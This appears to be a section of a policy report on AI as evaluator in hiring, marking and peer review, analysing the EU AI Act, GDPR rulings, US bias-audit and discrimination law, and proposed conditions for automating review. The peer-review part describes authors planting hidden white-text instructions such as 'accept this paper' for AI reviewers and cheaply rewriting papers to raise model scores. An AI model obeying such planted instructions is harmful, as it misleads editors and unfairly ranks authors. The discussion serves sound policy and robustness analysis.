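Few institutions defend using AI as the sole evaluator for important decisions. Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, said in 2024 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work would not comply with its rules, because they require human judgment. The staff, students and advisers whom OPRAISE consulted did not support AI as a sole evaluator either. Most places have not adopted proposals for AI to decide legal cases at first instance.

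Hiring is the main exception. About a fifth of companies in the survey cited by Wilson and colleagues let AI reject applicants without human review. AI therefore has its least restricted role in a field where applicants have little chance to find out why they failed, and where models showed some of their strongest preferences for AI-written text.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, gives exam scoring and CV-sorting software as examples. The Act's Annex III has the full list:

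- In education, it covers systems that decide admissions or evaluate learning outcomes.
- In employment, it covers systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates.
- In the justice system, it covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case.

The list does not mention peer review or research grants, so the uses with the best evidence on presentation sensitivity mostly fall outside it.

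Article 6(3) exempts a listed use if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, and preparatory tasks. It also covers checks for departures from earlier decisions, and the Act's preamble gives the example of flagging a teacher who may have strayed from her usual grading pattern. Translating a student's essay or tidying an examiner's comments would probably qualify.

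A company could not easily use this exemption for a CV screener by calling the tool preparatory. Under the Act, a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. An AI that ranks essays before a lecturer reads them is a harder case. A university could call the ranking preparatory, but research on anchoring gives good reason to think the ranking would influence the lecturer's marks.

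Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It mentions automation bias by name and requires that overseers be able to disregard or override the system's output. These requirements do more to make a reviewer willing to disagree with the system than to help her notice when a polished application is mediocre.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the provision most relevant to presentation, requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and as much resilience as possible to errors and inconsistencies. An AI essay marker arguably breaches it if the mark for knowledge changes when a student changes only the style. The provider might reply that clear writing is part of good work. The Act sets no numerical limit, so its text alone doesn't settle whether a shift of 0.3 points on a ten-point scale is too much.

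These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 but are not yet in force. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as exam markers and CV screeners, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to set out how providers can comply, as Data Protection Report (2026) explains. But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the Omnibus postponed the problem without fixing it.

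Whether the delay helps address presentation sensitivity depends on what the standards require. If they require providers to test how their systems respond to content-preserving rewrites, regulators would have a way to check compliance with Article 15. If they don't, providers might reasonably concentrate on group bias, for which the law gives clearer guidance. The Omnibus also favors work on group bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Rewrite tests don't require data on anyone's ethnicity or health, so providers could have run them without this change.

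Two parts of the Act already apply. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, which could include training on automation bias. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ban covers using AI to infer an applicant's enthusiasm from their voice but not from text, so an employer may still use a model that favours enthusiastic prose.

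### Data protection and decisions without a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The automatic rejection of job applicants is an obvious candidate for this rule.

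An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every score. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

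The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells candidate scores to employers. If recruiters nearly always follow the scores, having a human formally make the final decision may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants' choices followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. But SCHUFA was about credit, so applying it to hiring is an inference, and a court would have to look at how recruiters used the scores in practice.

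Article 22 concerns only who makes a decision, so a human reviewer who is equally impressed by polish would satisfy it. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) may be more useful to someone who suspects she lost a place because of presentation. In that case, the Court of Justice held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and suggested that an organisation could describe how far different data would have changed the result. The court had already decided in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's exam answers are personal data. A student might therefore ask how her mark would have changed if she had expressed the same answer differently, which is very close to a robustness test on one essay. As far as the published debate on AI marking shows, no court has yet applied the two rulings in this way.

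Students' right to an explanation comes mainly from the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, which the Austrian case was about, although OPRAISE attributes it to Article 22. Britain has changed its version of the law since leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them contest the result with a person.

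### American laws that compare groups

New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Such an audit can miss a screener's sensitivity to presentation. Suppose an AI screener selects 40% of applicants with polished CVs and 20% of equally qualified applicants with plain ones. If half the men and half the women polish their CVs, the screener selects 30% of each group. The impact ratio is therefore 1, even though polish doubles an applicant's chance of being selected.

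The result changes if the groups polish their CVs at different rates. If 80% of one ethnic group and 20% of another do so, the selection rates are 36% and 24%, and the ratio falls to 0.67. US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The audit would then reveal a problem, but not that wording caused it. The city's law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, so an employer that gives the AI score little formal weight may not need an audit.

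*Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known American lawsuit on AI hiring, is also about discrimination against groups. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday after employers that used its system rejected him for more than 100 jobs. A federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

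If the plaintiff in such a case shows unequal outcomes, presentation could matter at the next step, where an employer accused of disparate racial impact has to show that its criterion is job-related and necessary. That would be harder to show if rewriting warehouse applicants' CVs changed their scores. An applicant from no disadvantaged group could not reach this step, however unfairly the screener treated her plain CV.

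California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated employment decisions. Its privacy regulations go further by requiring businesses that use automated decision-making for significant decisions to give notice, explain how the system works and, in many cases, let people opt out. Businesses that already use such systems must comply from 1 January 2027. An employer can refuse an opt-out from a hiring tool that only assesses ability if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Of the American rules discussed here, this condition comes closest to requiring that an evaluator measure what it is supposed to measure. A tool that scores applicants for a programming job on their prose arguably doesn't work for its purpose.

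Colorado's 2024 AI Act would require developers and users of AI to take reasonable care against discrimination in decisions about education, jobs and other important matters. Its protected characteristics include limited proficiency in English, so it would cover one common way that presentation puts people at a disadvantage. It would not help a fluent applicant who is marked down for writing cautiously. Lawmakers postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026 to allow time to revise it, so the 2024 text shows the state's general approach but may not match an employer's exact duties.

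### Conditions for automating peer review

Baumann and colleagues say conferences should not automate reviews unless the system preserves the variety of expert opinion and authors cannot easily raise their scores without improving the science. They consider these conditions necessary but not sufficient, because a community would still have to decide who is accountable for mistakes.

One objection is that human reviewers are biased and inconsistent too. The reply is that models, unlike people, largely share their errors, so one rewriting method works on many of them. This is a good argument about wording but a less convincing one about human bias in general, since a Nobel laureate's name impressed many independent reviewers at once. The important difference may be how easily an author can exploit the bias. Authors can't gain a laureate's reputation for their next submission, but Baumann and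 colleagues rewrote a paper for about $0.25.

Another objection is that rewriting improves papers. Critics of fully automatic rewrites agree that AI can make a paper more readable, but they object when the rewrite adds no experiments and no author has checked it. That criticism doesn't cover an author who checks every line and still gains from bolder wording. Conferences could punish invented results under existing rules, but would find it much harder to punish confident sentences that are true.

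Current rules for authors reflect this difficulty. ICML rejects papers that contain hidden instructions to an AI reviewer, and guidelines in South Korea ban them too, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). But Baumann and colleagues point out that authors can polish a paper for an AI reviewer without breaking any current conference policy. An author can therefore tailor claims of novelty to those the model rates highly, though not write "accept this paper" in white text.

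The remaining objections are that AI will improve and that nobody can enforce a ban. Baumann and colleagues answer that future progress doesn't justify using a system that fails today, and that they oppose only the automation of judgments that affect acceptance. The first answer also limits their own case, because a failure by the models they tested doesn't show that a newer one would fail too.

Their diversity condition also depends on the AI's role. Replacing four human reviewers with four copies of a model would narrow the range of opinions. Adding one AI review to four human ones, roughly as AAAI did, probably wouldn't, unless the human reviewers read the AI review first.

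### Human authority and author-run reviews

OPRAISE sets different conditions for universities. AI marks should be stable, agree with human judgment and show no systematic bias, and each university should check this with its own essays. These conditions do not include resistance to gaming. Agreement with human marks on old essays is weak evidence of such resistance, because those students were not writing for an AI marker. A model could pass OPRAISE's tests in its first year and become less accurate in its second, once students had learned which features earn high marks.

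OPRAISE's advisory board also insists that people keep final authority over marks, however good the AI becomes. One reason is that staff and students value human contact, which robustness tests don't measure.

King and Worthington found that AI gave better reviews than well-paid experts, and they discuss how journals might respond. In one option, which Turner quotes, a journal would publish an official prompt. Authors would use it to review their papers, revise them, and submit the final AI review with a letter about any remaining disagreements. Turner suggests that the editor could also get a second AI review from a private prompt, ask human reviewers about hard cases, and make the decision. He thinks an accountable person has to judge whether a sound paper is important enough to publish.

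This arrangement uses AI as King and Worthington tested it, to advise authors who wanted to improve their drafts. It would also give every author unlimited practice against the official evaluator. If the editor treats the final AI review as a list of resolved problems, the practice mostly helps, because authors will run missing checks and correct mistakes. If she treats the review's tone or recommendation as evidence of quality, the journal fails Baumann and colleagues' second condition about as badly as it could.

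A private prompt would offer limited protection. When Li, Wang and colleagues gave AI reviewers much stricter instructions, bold versions of papers kept their advantage over cautious ones. So an author who had practised on the public prompt would probably do well on the private one too, especially if the same model ran both.

Secrecy also conflicts with another of Baumann and colleagues' demands, that conferences publish their prompts and model versions so outsiders can check them. Publishing them makes gaming easier, at least in the short term. A journal could do both by keeping the second prompt private until it has made its decisions and then publishing it. It should still test robustness as if authors knew the prompt, because thousands of them will try to guess it.
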